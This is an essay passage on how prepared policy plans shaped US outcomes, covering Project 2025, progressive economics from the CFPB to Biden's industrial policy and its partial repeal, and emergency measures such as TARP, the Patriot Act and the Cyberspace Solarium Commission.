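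These events closely match the page, and the result will be much harder to undo than an executive order. But conservative lawyers had been attacking *Humphrey's Executor* for decades, and the Court had already narrowed it in 2020. The justices' appointments mattered far more than Hamilton's paragraph. The donors who paid for law and economics programmes and the Federalist Society probably did more to bring about this outcome than Heritage's manual did.

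Ending federal money for public broadcasting required Congress to act. In his part of the chapter *Media Agencies*, Mike Gonzalez of Heritage writes that every Republican president since Nixon had tried to end the funding and failed. He thought it would be easy if the president refused to sign any spending bill that included it. Vought's office instead asked Congress to cancel money it had already approved, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress agreed in July 2025. The idea was fifty years old, and it succeeded because Vought's office knew a better procedure than the one in the book. In a letter to Trump that November, published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2025), members of Congress warned that the cut endangered stations in places with no other local outlet.

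Small, unusual recommendations are better evidence of the book's influence, since fewer people would have thought of them independently. Namdar objected to Radio Free Europe's Hungarian service, arguing that Hungary was a democratic, pro-American ally. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Project 2025 Kneecapped the US Press* reports that the administration shut the service down in November 2025 for criticizing Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister. But Trump's friendship with Orbán would have been reason enough to shut it down without the book.

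### The America First Policy Institute and Heritage's troubles

Between Trump's two terms, Sherk worked at the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded in 2021. The institute also prepared for January 2025, reportedly by drafting almost 300 executive orders, but it kept the drafts private, so Democrats had no published plan to criticize. Linda McMahon, who chaired the institute's board, helped to run the transition and became education secretary. Its president, Brooke Rollins, became agriculture secretary, and Trump chose Pam Bondi, another of its senior figures, as attorney general.

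Measured by senior appointments, the institute had at least as much influence as Heritage and suffered much less political damage. But its founders were loyal to one man, and a plan kept private is no use to a different candidate. Secrecy also shielded the plan from criticism that might have improved it. Heritage's plan was public, so voters in 2024 could read it and object to it.

Heritage has struggled since Trump's return, even as his administration has adopted many of its proposals. In October 2025 Roberts publicly defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson over a friendly interview with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Staff and trustees protested, some resigned, and several senior officials left for a group founded by Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president. Heritage's email to donors in June 2026 was part of an effort to regain its place as the leading conservative think tank. The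 next inauguration is in January 2029, so on the schedule Dans recommended, Heritage should already be writing the next manual. Some of the people it would have asked to help now work for Pence's group.

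## Progressive economics from the 2008 crisis to the industrial policy of 2021 and 2022

When the 2008 financial crisis came, American progressives had one financial reform worked out well enough to become law. In the summer of 2007, the small journal *Democracy* had published *Unsafe at Any Rate* by Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who studied bankruptcy. Warren pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could refinance into a mortgage with the same chance of putting them on the street. She proposed a federal agency to check loans for safety, and in 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

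Progressives had much less ready on the other questions the crisis raised. They spent the next decade building think tanks and raising money to be better prepared for the next crisis, which was the pandemic. They won a great deal in 2021 and 2022, but much of it was gone by the end of 2025.

### From a magazine article to a federal agency

Warren's main complaint was that the rules for a lender depended on what kind of company it was, not on what it sold. By her figures, federally regulated banks and thrifts made 23% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) in 2005, and companies with no federal supervision made 52%. A lender that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its charter. Bank regulators mainly wanted banks to stay solvent, so they paid more attention to profits than to customers. Warren proposed a single commission, modeled on the Consumer Product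 Safety Commission, which had regulated household goods since the 1970s. It would collect data, set disclosure rules and review new types of loans before lenders could offer them.

The idea spread quickly. John Edwards adopted it while running for the Democratic presidential nomination, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. Bar-Gill and Warren (2008) argued for it at length in a law-review article, *Making Credit Safer*, and members of Congress introduced bills in both houses in March 2009. The Tobin Project, a research network where Warren had first circulated a draft, then asked five experts to comment on the design. In *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (Porter, Draut and colleagues, 2009), the law professor Katherine Porter argued that the toaster was the wrong comparison, because a toaster that catches fire is bad for everyone, while a loan that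 ruins one household may get another through a bad month. She preferred to model the commission on the drug regulator and use clinical trials to find out how often a type of loan harms the people who take it.

The Obama administration sent Congress its own bill at the end of June 2009. Michael Barr, the Treasury official who presented it, told the Senate that consumer protection had "just experienced massive failure" (Barr 2009, in *Creating a Consumer Financial Protection Agency*). The financial industry and most Republicans in Congress fought the bill (*The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection*, 2011). The bureau that came out of the bargaining can write rules, examine lenders and sue them. It can't approve loans in advance, which had been the central part of Warren's proposal, or cap interest rates, and car dealers won an exemption.

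Warren came to Washington in late 2008 to chair the panel overseeing the bank rescue, and in 2010 Obama asked her to set up the bureau she had proposed. She spent a year hiring its staff, but the White House decided not to nominate her as director, according to The New York Times' *Elizabeth Warren Lost Her Dream Job but Gained a Path to 2020* (2019). She ran for the Senate instead.

The proposal went from article to law in three years, far faster than the Institute of Economic Affairs' ideas, which took decades. It helped that the bureau cost little and dealt with something that had just visibly failed. Warren had also argued for it on market grounds, because competition can't work when customers don't know what they are buying, so supporters didn't have to give up their existing beliefs about the economy.

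### What progressives lacked in 2009

The theory behind economic stimulus was seventy years old, but nobody had prepared Congress for how much money would be needed. In December 2008 Christina Romer, who was about to chair Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that making up the shortfall in the economy would take about $1.8 trillion. Lawrence Summers, the senior economic adviser, thought Congress would never accept that figure and kept it out of the memo to Obama. Congress passed $787 billion in February 2009, and unemployment reached 10% that October. Progressives also had no draft law ready to continue aid automatically until unemployment fell.

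On housing, reformers did have a proposal, a bill to let bankruptcy judges reduce a mortgage to the value of the house. It failed in the Senate in April 2009 by 45 votes to 51, with a dozen Democrats voting against it. The administration instead paid lenders to modify loans. It hoped to help three or four million homeowners, but by the end of 2011 fewer than a million had received a permanent modification.

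In January 2010 Obama backed a proposal by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to stop banks from trading for their own profit. The government had already rescued the largest banks by then, and several had grown by buying failed rivals. In May a Senate amendment to cap their size got only 33 votes. Better preparation might have produced a larger stimulus, but reformers mostly lacked the votes to change housing and banking policy.

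### New think tanks and the Hewlett money

In November 2013 John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, and the economist Heather Boushey started the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They wanted more young economists to study inequality and more politicians to hear about the results. *Podesta Starting a Think Tank on Inequality* (Leonhardt, 2013) reports that the Sandler Foundation provided the initial funding and that the founders planned to give out a few million dollars a year in research grants.

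The Roosevelt Institute was older, but in 2015 its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, and his colleagues gave it a new program with the report *Rewriting the Rules*. They argued that inequality came from choices about the rules of the economy, such as those governing companies and unions. The Ford Foundation gave the institute $1 million for 2018 and $4 million for 2019 to 2022. By 2022 the institute had a budget of $15 million and about 60 staff, according to Blue Tent's *Roosevelt Institute*, a guide for donors that strongly recommends giving to it.

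Two smaller groups followed. The Groundwork Collaborative began in 2018 as a project of the New Venture Fund, a charity that hosts other people's projects, and concentrated on how progressives talk about the economy. Employ America started in 2019 because its founders thought the federal government had done far too little about unemployment after the financial crisis.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife set up, paid for much of the wider effort. In March 2018 its board approved $10 million over two years to seek a successor to market liberalism, and in 2020 it committed another $50 million over five years. Hewlett Foundation's *Economy and Society Initiative Grantmaking Strategy* (2020) describes a plan to copy the free-market funders, including by founding small versions of the Mont Pelerin Society in economics, law and political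 science. In 2022 Hewlett and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, committed about $40 million to university centers, $35 million of it from Hewlett (Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Academic Institutions Get $40 Million to Promote Rethinking About the Economy*). By the end of 2023 Hewlett's program was spending over $30 million a year.

According to the strategy paper, Hewlett's staff thought there were already "policies aplenty" on climate change and inequality, and that Congress would keep rejecting them until people's basic assumptions about markets changed. They expected this to take decades, so most of the money went to general arguments rather than new policy proposals. But the opportunity to change policy came almost immediately, because the pandemic had begun before the board's five-year commitment was announced. The paper takes this into account and calls the recovery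 a chance not to "repeat the mistake of 2009".

The new organizations had more immediate influence through their people. Felicia Wong, who ran the Roosevelt Institute, advised Joe Biden's transition team, and Blue Tent counts 15 people with ties to the institute who worked in his administration. Boushey joined the Council of Economic Advisers. Jennifer Harris, who ran Hewlett's program, worked in the White House and then returned to Hewlett. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) says the "fingerprints" of Hewlett's grantees are on Biden's industrial policy and his measures against monopolies. The claim about monopolies is easier to support, because Hewlett funded the Open Markets Institute, where Lina Khan had worked on monopolies before she became head of the Federal Trade Commission at 32.

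### The child tax credit

The child tax credit dates from 1997. By 2018 it was worth up to $2,000 a child, but the families who needed it most received less, because the amount depended on having earnings or owing tax. About a third of children got only part of the credit or none of it.

Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic congresswoman, had been introducing bills to enlarge the child tax credit since 2003. In 2017 Senators Michael Bennet and Sherrod Brown proposed $300 a month for each child under six and $250 for older children, including those whose parents earned nothing. In 2019 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, which Congress had asked to find ways of halving child poverty, published estimates for twenty policies, including an allowance of $3,000 a year per child that it estimated would reduce child poverty from 13% to under 8%. Researchers at Columbia University were producing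 similar estimates for the bills, so by 2021 supporters had a worked-out policy with estimates of its cost and its effect on child poverty.

The relief act that Biden signed in March 2021 raised the child tax credit to Bennet and Brown's amounts, but only for one year. Monthly payments began in July. The share of children in poverty, by the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record. The credit kept about 2.9 million children out of poverty that year. In 2022, after the larger credit had expired, the rate rose to 12.4%. The relief act's stimulus checks also reduced child poverty in 2021 and had ended by 2022, so the credit doesn't account for all of the fall and rise.

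Democrats had expected the payments to be too popular to end. Every Senate Republican opposed renewal, and the Senate was split 50–50, so the Democrats needed every Democratic vote. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, wanted parents to have to work to qualify and worried about the cost and inflation. In December 2021 he announced that he would not vote for the bill containing the extension. Economists at the University of Chicago had predicted that a permanent version would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working. Studies of the 2021 payments found no clear drop in employment, but they are a weak test of that prediction, since few people would quit a job over six months of checks.

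*The Post-Neoliberal Delusion* (Furman 2025) is the most discussed criticism of Biden's economic policy. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, blames Republicans for blocking renewal of the expanded child tax credit. He leaves out Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator whose vote would have been enough to pass it. Furman also points out that inflation reduced the real value of the old $2,000 credit by a fifth over Biden's term. In 2025 Republicans raised the credit to $2,200 and linked it to prices, but left the poorest families without the full amount.

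### How the relief act came to cost $1.9 trillion

No think tank set the size of the 2021 relief act. Its best-known item, a $1,400 check, began with Donald Trump. In December 2020 Congress agreed on $600 a person, and Trump demanded $2,000. Democrats promised the difference while campaigning in Georgia's two Senate runoffs, and won both. Senator Joe Manchin delayed the bill in March until Democrats cut the weekly unemployment supplement from $400 to $300, but he hardly changed its total cost.

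Furman estimates that output was about 3% below its pre-pandemic forecast when Biden took office, so about $650 billion would have filled the gap. The act cost almost three times that. It sent around $500 billion to state and local governments, although their revenue had already recovered. Furman thinks Biden's advisers were correcting for 2009, when the stimulus was too small, and didn't change course when the economic news improved. They had also come to believe in running the economy "hot", which means letting demand outrun supply so that employers have to compete for workers and raise wages.

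The think tanks' ideas did affect this. For ten years they had argued that the mistake in 2009 was being too cautious. The appendix to Hewlett's 2020 paper looks forward to governments spending more "without worrying about inflation quite so frantically," which had become bad advice a few months later.

### Chips, clean energy and Joe Manchin

Progressive economists welcomed industrial policy, but they didn't write most of the two acts that made it law in August 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $39 billion in grants for semiconductor factories in the United States and a tax credit worth 25% of the investment. Its supporters were mostly worried about China and about relying on Taiwan for advanced chips. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the original bill in June 2020, during Trump's presidency, with the chip industry's support. Congress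 created the grant program in January 2021 and funded it a year and a half later. Biden's Commerce Department then added some progressive conditions, such as requiring companies that sought the largest grants to have a plan for their workers' child care.

The Inflation Reduction Act was mainly a climate law despite its name, with an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate. Wind power had received tax credits since 1992. Since 2015, Senator Ron Wyden had proposed replacing the separate credits for each technology with one for any source of electricity that produced no carbon emissions, and the act adopted his proposal. The credit for making solar equipment in America came from Senator Jon Ossoff. Axios' *Philanthropy's post-neoliberal vision for democracy* (2022) cites the act as a sign of philanthropy's influence on government. This is fair in that foundations had paid for a lot of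 climate advocacy, but the act's main tools came from senators and their staffs.

Manchin decided what else went into the bill. Biden's original plan included paid leave, child care and the larger child tax credit, and the House passed a version of it in November 2021. The bill Manchin agreed to in July 2022 had none of these. He had already blocked a program to pay utilities that switched to clean power quickly and charge those that didn't. He also removed a bonus for electric cars built by union workers, limited the car credit to vehicles with enough battery material from the United States or friendly countries, and tied new offshore wind leases to new oil and gas leases.

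Employ America had more direct influence on a smaller policy. The group urged the Energy Department to refill the government's oil reserve at prices agreed in advance, because a guaranteed buyer would give drillers a reason to invest. The department changed its rules to allow such purchases and then bought oil this way, as Employ America reported. The policy did not need Manchin's vote, and the people who thought of it could explain it to the few officials who had to approve it.

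### The inflation dispute

Inflation rose from about 2% to a peak of 9% in June 2022, and over four years prices went up by about 20%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated in 2022 that American government aid had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Their estimate covers all aid since the start of the pandemic, and the 2021 act provided a little over a third of that aid. The act's proportional share would be about one point, but its true share is probably higher because its money came last, when the economy had the least room to produce more.

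Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages. They found that the tight labor market mattered little at first and more later. Furman doesn't think the shortages excuse the government, because American demand caused some of them. In 2021 Americans spent nearly 30% more on durable goods than before the pandemic, and ports handled 19% more cargo, so the ships waiting offshore were partly a result of the stimulus checks. He accepts that the war in Ukraine and the pandemic also raised prices, and that Europe suffered worse energy shocks.

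Most of these findings are compatible. The 2021 act made inflation noticeably worse, and the United States would have had high inflation without it.

### Repeal and survival

In November 2024 voters elected Trump again, and 75% of them told exit pollsters that inflation had caused their family hardship. In July 2025 he signed a tax law that repealed many of the clean-energy credits. The credits for buying electric cars ended that September, and those for home solar panels and insulation ended in December. To qualify for credits, wind and solar farms had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries for longer, with new limits on Chinese suppliers.

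Four months earlier, Furman had written that the act's reliance on corporate subsidies "should make it politically resilient", because oil companies and the Chamber of Commerce wanted to keep parts of it. Many Democrats had also counted on the act lasting, because most of the new factory investment was going to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to keep the credits, but nearly all 21 voted for the repeal in July. The companies' lobbying seems to have saved some credits, but not those that Trump most disliked.

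The CHIPS Act has done better, even though Trump called it a "horrible, horrible thing" in a speech to Congress. Biden's officials had signed contracts for more than $30 billion before they left office, and Republicans raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% in the same law that cut the energy credits. In August 2025 the administration turned $8.9 billion in federal awards to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company, a more direct state role in industry than Biden had attempted. Employ America has also won support for its idea of a government reserve of critical minerals, which is part of a bill it has endorsed.

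### Why so much of it came apart

Progressives disagree about whether they lost because of a weak coalition, slow delivery, bad luck or bad ideas. The votes support the first explanation.

| Measure | Senate vote | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2010) | 60–39, with three Republicans | Open, with its maximum budget cut by almost half |
| Larger child tax credit (2021) | 50–49, no Republicans | Expired after one year |
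| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | 64–33, with 17 Republicans | In force, with a larger tax credit |
| Clean-energy credits (2022) | 51–50, no Republicans | Ended or ending for cars, homes, wind and solar |

The two measures that Republicans helped to pass have lasted longer. But funding for the chip factories may have lasted because of their military value, which would have won Republican votes in any case. Three Republican votes in 2010 didn't protect the consumer bureau from Russell Vought, who became its acting director in 2025, ordered its staff to stop nearly all work and tried to dismiss most of them.

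Slow delivery explains some of the disappointment. A 2021 infrastructure law set aside about $42 billion for broadband, but the program hadn't connected any homes by the 2024 election. Furman finds that construction costs rose so fast that real infrastructure spending fell by 17% between mid-2019 and mid-2024. But fast delivery was not enough to save the child tax credit, which reached most families within four months and still expired.

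Bad luck played a part. Governing parties lost votes across the rich world in 2024, whatever their economic policies, and Furman admits that the global part of inflation alone might have been enough to defeat the Democrats. Manchin's power was also partly luck, since one more Democratic senator could have made his vote unnecessary, though other Democrats might then have raised their own objections.

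Furman blames the ideas. He thinks Biden's advisers stopped taking budgets and trade-offs seriously, and he cites a study co-written by two former Biden officials, which found that a carbon tax of $12 a ton would cut emissions about as much as the whole Inflation Reduction Act. Robert Kuttner, a founder of the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, replies that Obama's team, with Furman at its center, did too little after 2008 and so helped elect Trump the first time. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who funds progressive economics, defends the new thinking as "valuable and transformative" in *Wait a second, Jason*. Furman is more convincing about the relief act than about the rest. Congress had rejected carbon taxes for decades, and he concedes that Biden could have done little more on climate given the politics.

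Other critics think the ideas were too timid. Parmar (2026) argues that Hewlett's program mostly served competition with China and left corporate power intact, with "only marginal relief on inequality." The surviving policies fit that description fairly well. Chip subsidies outlasted Biden's presidency, while the payments that reached the poorest children lasted six months. LPE Project's *Post-Neoliberalism Is the New Centrism* notes that a later gathering of people from the movement didn't discuss climate change or racial justice.

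The relief act also shows a risk of preparing for a crisis by studying the previous one. In 2009 the economy needed more spending than Congress would approve, and progressives spent the next decade working to prevent a repeat. In 2021, however, households had about $1.5 trillion in extra savings and were waiting for shops to reopen. Progressives had a general argument for spending more ready, and it had supporters in the White House, but they still lacked a law that would tie the amount of aid to the state of the economy, so that aid would stop when people no longer needed it.

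## Emergency plans written in months: the 2008 bank rescue, the Patriot Act and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In 2008 progressives had few detailed plans for a financial crisis, and the Treasury had only a plan of about ten pages, written a few months earlier. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm for people worried about AI, groups the bank rescue that followed with the Patriot Act of 2001 and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. It argues that Congress responds to a crisis by passing what somebody has already written. This is partly true, but the post gets important details wrong about the bank rescue and cybersecurity.

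### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in July 2006 and almost immediately told President George W. Bush that a financial crisis was overdue. He expected the trouble to come from hedge funds and derivatives. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History* he says he never mentioned mortgages. His staff worked through scenarios. They missed the actual crisis, but Paulson thinks the exercise was worthwhile because it got the agencies used to working together.

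In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to JPMorgan. Two aides to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse, titled "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". It went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April, as Swagel recounts in *The Financial Crisis* (2009). In April Paulson took both men to show it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

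The memo gave the government four options. It could buy bad mortgage securities from the banks, insure those securities against losses, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky home loans into government-guaranteed ones so that fewer borrowers would default. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion, because one estimate put the mortgage losses of American financial institutions at $250 billion.

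All four options dealt with a shortage of capital, which is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $92 of debts, so its capital is $8. If its mortgage securities lose $5 in value, it has only $3 left to absorb further losses. If the government buys the securities for what they are now worth, the bank swaps securities for cash and still has $3 of capital. The purchase helps only if the government overpays, or if a very large program raises the price of everything the bank still holds. If the government instead buys $5 of new shares in the bank, its capital returns to $8.

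Paulson preferred to buy the securities. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three officials who worked on the rescue, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that he opposed almost anything people could call nationalization and feared that banks would struggle to recover under government ownership.

All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury didn't ask for one that spring. The economy was still growing and tax rebates from an earlier stimulus were just going out, so Swagel couldn't imagine Congress agreeing. Jester and colleagues also worried that asking for emergency powers and being refused might set off the panic they were trying to prevent.

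### Three pages in September

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Within days investors were pulling cash out of money market funds, which many companies relied on for short-term loans. On the 18th Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the economy was in serious danger. On the 20th the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy "mortgage-related assets".

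The idea for the bank rescue was about six months old by September 2008, but the three-page bill was probably a few days old. According to gabsherm, the Treasury had drafted the bill months before the crisis, but the officials' own accounts don't support this. Kashkari told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the plan began as a contingency six to nine months earlier, and that he and his colleagues worked out the details in the last few weeks. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), he described the memo as ten pages of very high-level ideas with "No details". Swagel calls the September options familiar from the spring, but he mentions a bill only in September. The sum had also risen by $200 billion since the spring.

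The bill was also poorly written for its readers. One section barred any court or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Swagel says that the Treasury meant the text as a starting point and that its brevity was a mistake. Congress responded by adding a special inspector general, audits, and the oversight panel that Elizabeth Warren chaired.

On 29 September the House rejected the negotiated bill by 228 votes to 205, with two thirds of Republicans voting against it even though President Bush supported it. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 to 171. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

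By then, Bernanke and Treasury aides were telling Paulson that he would probably have to put capital into the banks. The plan to buy securities had proved very hard to carry out quickly. There were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans, and the Treasury's advisers thought it would take until December to run even small test auctions. Buying shares was simpler and would support more lending per dollar, because a bank can lend $8 to $12 for each dollar of new capital.

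The Treasury presented the new program to the banks on 13 October, ten days after the act passed. It set aside $250 billion to buy nonvoting preferred shares. Each bank could sell shares worth between 1% and 3% of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The shares paid the government 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, which encouraged banks to take the money and later repay it.

None of this would have been legal under the three-page bill, which covered only mortgage-related assets. The final act added a second definition of "troubled assets", which included any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged necessary to buy for financial stability. The prepared text set the size of the fund, but the rescue depended on this second definition, which came out of the negotiations. Swagel thinks an open request to buy shares in banks would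 have failed, because House Republicans would have balked and Democrats wouldn't have voted for something so unpopular without them.

The memo probably deserves little credit for the final choice, since many economists were calling for capital injections in September and Britain announced its own plan to buy stakes in banks on 8 October. It did save officials from thinking up the options during the worst week of the crisis. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* quotes Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, as saying "Plan beats no plan". But the Treasury would have benefited more if a few people had spent that summer figuring out how an auction of mortgage securities would work. They might have found out by August that auctions, Paulson's favorite option, would take months.

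Most of these emergency powers didn't last. The Treasury's authority to buy assets ended in October 2010. The same year, Congress stopped the Fed from lending to individual failing firms, as the Fed had done with Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Jester and colleagues say the bank program made taxpayers an overall profit but quickly became unpopular.

### The Patriot Act

The Patriot Act fits Friedman's account better than the bank rescue does, because Congress had already turned down some of the act's main surveillance powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers. Conservative Republicans such as Bob Barr worked with civil liberties groups to oppose them, and Congress left them out of the antiterrorism act it passed a year later. Officials kept asking and had won part of what they wanted by 2001.

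| Power | Before September 2001 | In the Patriot Act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone | Looser rules refused in 1996, then granted for criminal cases in 1998 | Extended to intelligence cases | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Searches that the owner learns about only afterwards | Dropped from a bill on methamphetamine in 2000 | Allowed for any federal crime | Permanent from the start |
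| Orders to record whom someone contacts online | Bills failed in 2000 | One order valid across the country | Permanent from the start |
| Business records in intelligence cases | Four types of company, from 1998 | Any record or object, from anyone | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Intelligence wiretaps that also serve a criminal case | Intelligence had to be "the purpose" | Intelligence need only be "a significant purpose" | Permanent since 2006 |

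The Patriot Act also revived much of a money-laundering bill that the Clinton Treasury had written. That bill died in 2000 after Senator Phil Gramm, the banking committee's chairman, opposed it.

The Justice Department sent Congress its draft on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks. Its lawyers could hardly have written so much so quickly without the earlier proposals. The House Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced the committee's text at the last minute with one much closer to the Senate's. In October, letters containing anthrax reached the Capitol, and staff had to leave their offices while the two houses settled the final version. The House passed it 357 to 66 on 24 October, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1 the next day. Bush signed it on 26 October, just over six weeks after the attacks.

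No official inquiry had reported by then. When Congress and the 9/11 Commission did investigate, they found that the CIA and the FBI had failed to share what they already knew about some of the hijackers. The provision in the last row of the table bears most directly on that failure, and it seems to have been the least prepared. The department first asked that intelligence need only be "a purpose" of the wiretap, and senators negotiated this up to "a significant purpose". The most fully prepared proposals were older requests, several from ordinary criminal investigations. Relying on whatever ideas are available in a crisis therefore has a weakness, apart from the objections to passing laws in an emergency at all, because the best-prepared ideas may not address what went wrong.

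The House committee wanted the new surveillance powers to expire after two years. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, also pressed for a sunset clause, and the final Patriot Act set 16 provisions to expire on 31 December 2005 unless Congress renewed them. The clause did not cover searches with delayed notice or orders covering online contacts. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent. It renewed the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, for a few years at a time, with little change until 2015.

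The Patriot Act's sunset clauses meant that some of its powers would end if Congress did nothing, but this helped critics little until they had evidence of how the government was using those powers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect records of nearly every phone call in the country. The provision was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters needed a new law to keep it. They got one on 2 June, after a lapse of a day, but it ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the remaining powers expired again, and the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on a renewal.

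### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In 2018 Congress used the annual defense bill to create the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was asked to develop a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. It was named after Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival policies toward the Soviet Union.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had 14 members: six outside experts, four senior executive branch officials, and four sitting members of Congress. The members of Congress were Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin. King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the commission. Its report came out on 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, which probably reduced the attention it received. The report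 made 82 recommendations, and the staff wrote legislative text for more than fifty proposals so that congressional committees could start from a draft bill.

The commission also timed its recommendations for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. King, Gallagher and Langevin all sat on the committees that write it. About 25 of the recommendations went into the next bill, including one for a new national cyber director in the White House. Chris Inglis, one of the commission's outside experts, was the first to hold the job.

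The SolarWinds hack became public on 13 December 2020. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network software that thousands of organizations used, and had broken into several federal agencies. The Senate had given the defense bill its final approval two days earlier. Trump vetoed it for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. So the commission's biggest success came through a regularly scheduled bill, which Congress had passed before the crisis that gabsherm connects with the commission's influence.

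The hack had more influence on a law about reporting cyber incidents. A private security company, FireEye, had discovered the intrusion, and no general law required companies to report such intrusions to the government. The commission had recommended one, but Congress passed it only 15 months later, in March 2022, after a ransomware attack that shut down a major fuel pipeline, a failed attempt to add the measure to the 2021 defense bill, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The act requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues detailed rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline.

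The post also says that the government implemented roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years. That figure probably combines two categories from the commission's 2024 assessment, which classed 48% of the original 82 recommendations as fully implemented and another 32% as nearing implementation. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a non-profit project, according to CPO Magazine, and it assesses progress every year.

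A year later the figures were 35% and 34%, according to Ma and Montgomery's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025). The number of completed recommendations had fallen from about 39 to about 29. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations lost that status, the first time this had happened, according to HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls Solarium Commission Reports on Unprecedented Setbacks* (2025). MeriTalk reports that the assessment attributes the decline partly to the change of president and partly to the Trump administration's staff cuts at CISA and at the State and Commerce Departments.

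Like Heritage, the project is scoring its own influence. But a group doing this usually wants the number to go up, so a large fall is easier to believe than Heritage's percentages. The measure also changes over time. *CSC 2.0 Report* (Edwards, 2023) gives 36.2% fully implemented for 2023, but that is out of 116 recommendations, including ones the commission had added since 2020.

An office created by a single vote still needs money and staff every year to stay useful, so recommendations of this kind are easy to undo without repealing anything. The Patriot Act's powers were harder to undo this way because they mostly removed limits on what investigators could do, and agencies had strong reasons to keep using them.

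### What insiders had that think tanks lack

In 2008 the government could take some steps under existing law. The Fed financed the Bear Stearns sale under an emergency lending power that dated from 1932. Using that power normally required five votes on the Fed's board, and only four members were available. They could act because Congress had changed the law after the September 11 attacks to let a smaller board use the power in an emergency. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds with a reserve that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilize the dollar. Think tanks have no such powers, and outsiders often don't know which ones exist. Swagel suggests that academics who propose to "force" banks to do something should have to cite, in the next sentence, the section of the legal code that allows it.

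Officials who write a plan inside government can also carry it out. Kashkari, who helped draft the memo, went on to run TARP. Heritage did something similar in 1981, but only because its candidate won and then hired people who had worked on the manual.

Swagel's account shows that the Treasury treated outside ideas differently. In March 2008 Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had been Reagan's chief economic adviser, proposed in *The Wall Street Journal* that the government lend homeowners money to pay down their mortgages. Treasury economists took the idea seriously enough to look up how well the tax authorities collect debts of that kind, but dropped it because it had no political support. Feldstein got a more careful reading than most think tanks can expect, but he wasn't there to change the plan when objections came up, whereas Kashkari and Swagel were there to revise theirs through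 more than a dozen drafts.

Part of the memo came from outsiders, since bankers and investors had been telling the Treasury for months to buy the bad assets. But Paulson saw the options as his own staff's work, and he was already meeting Bernanke for breakfast every week. The House did not share that trust. It rejected the rescue bill on 29 September, and most of the members who voted against it belonged to Paulson's own party.

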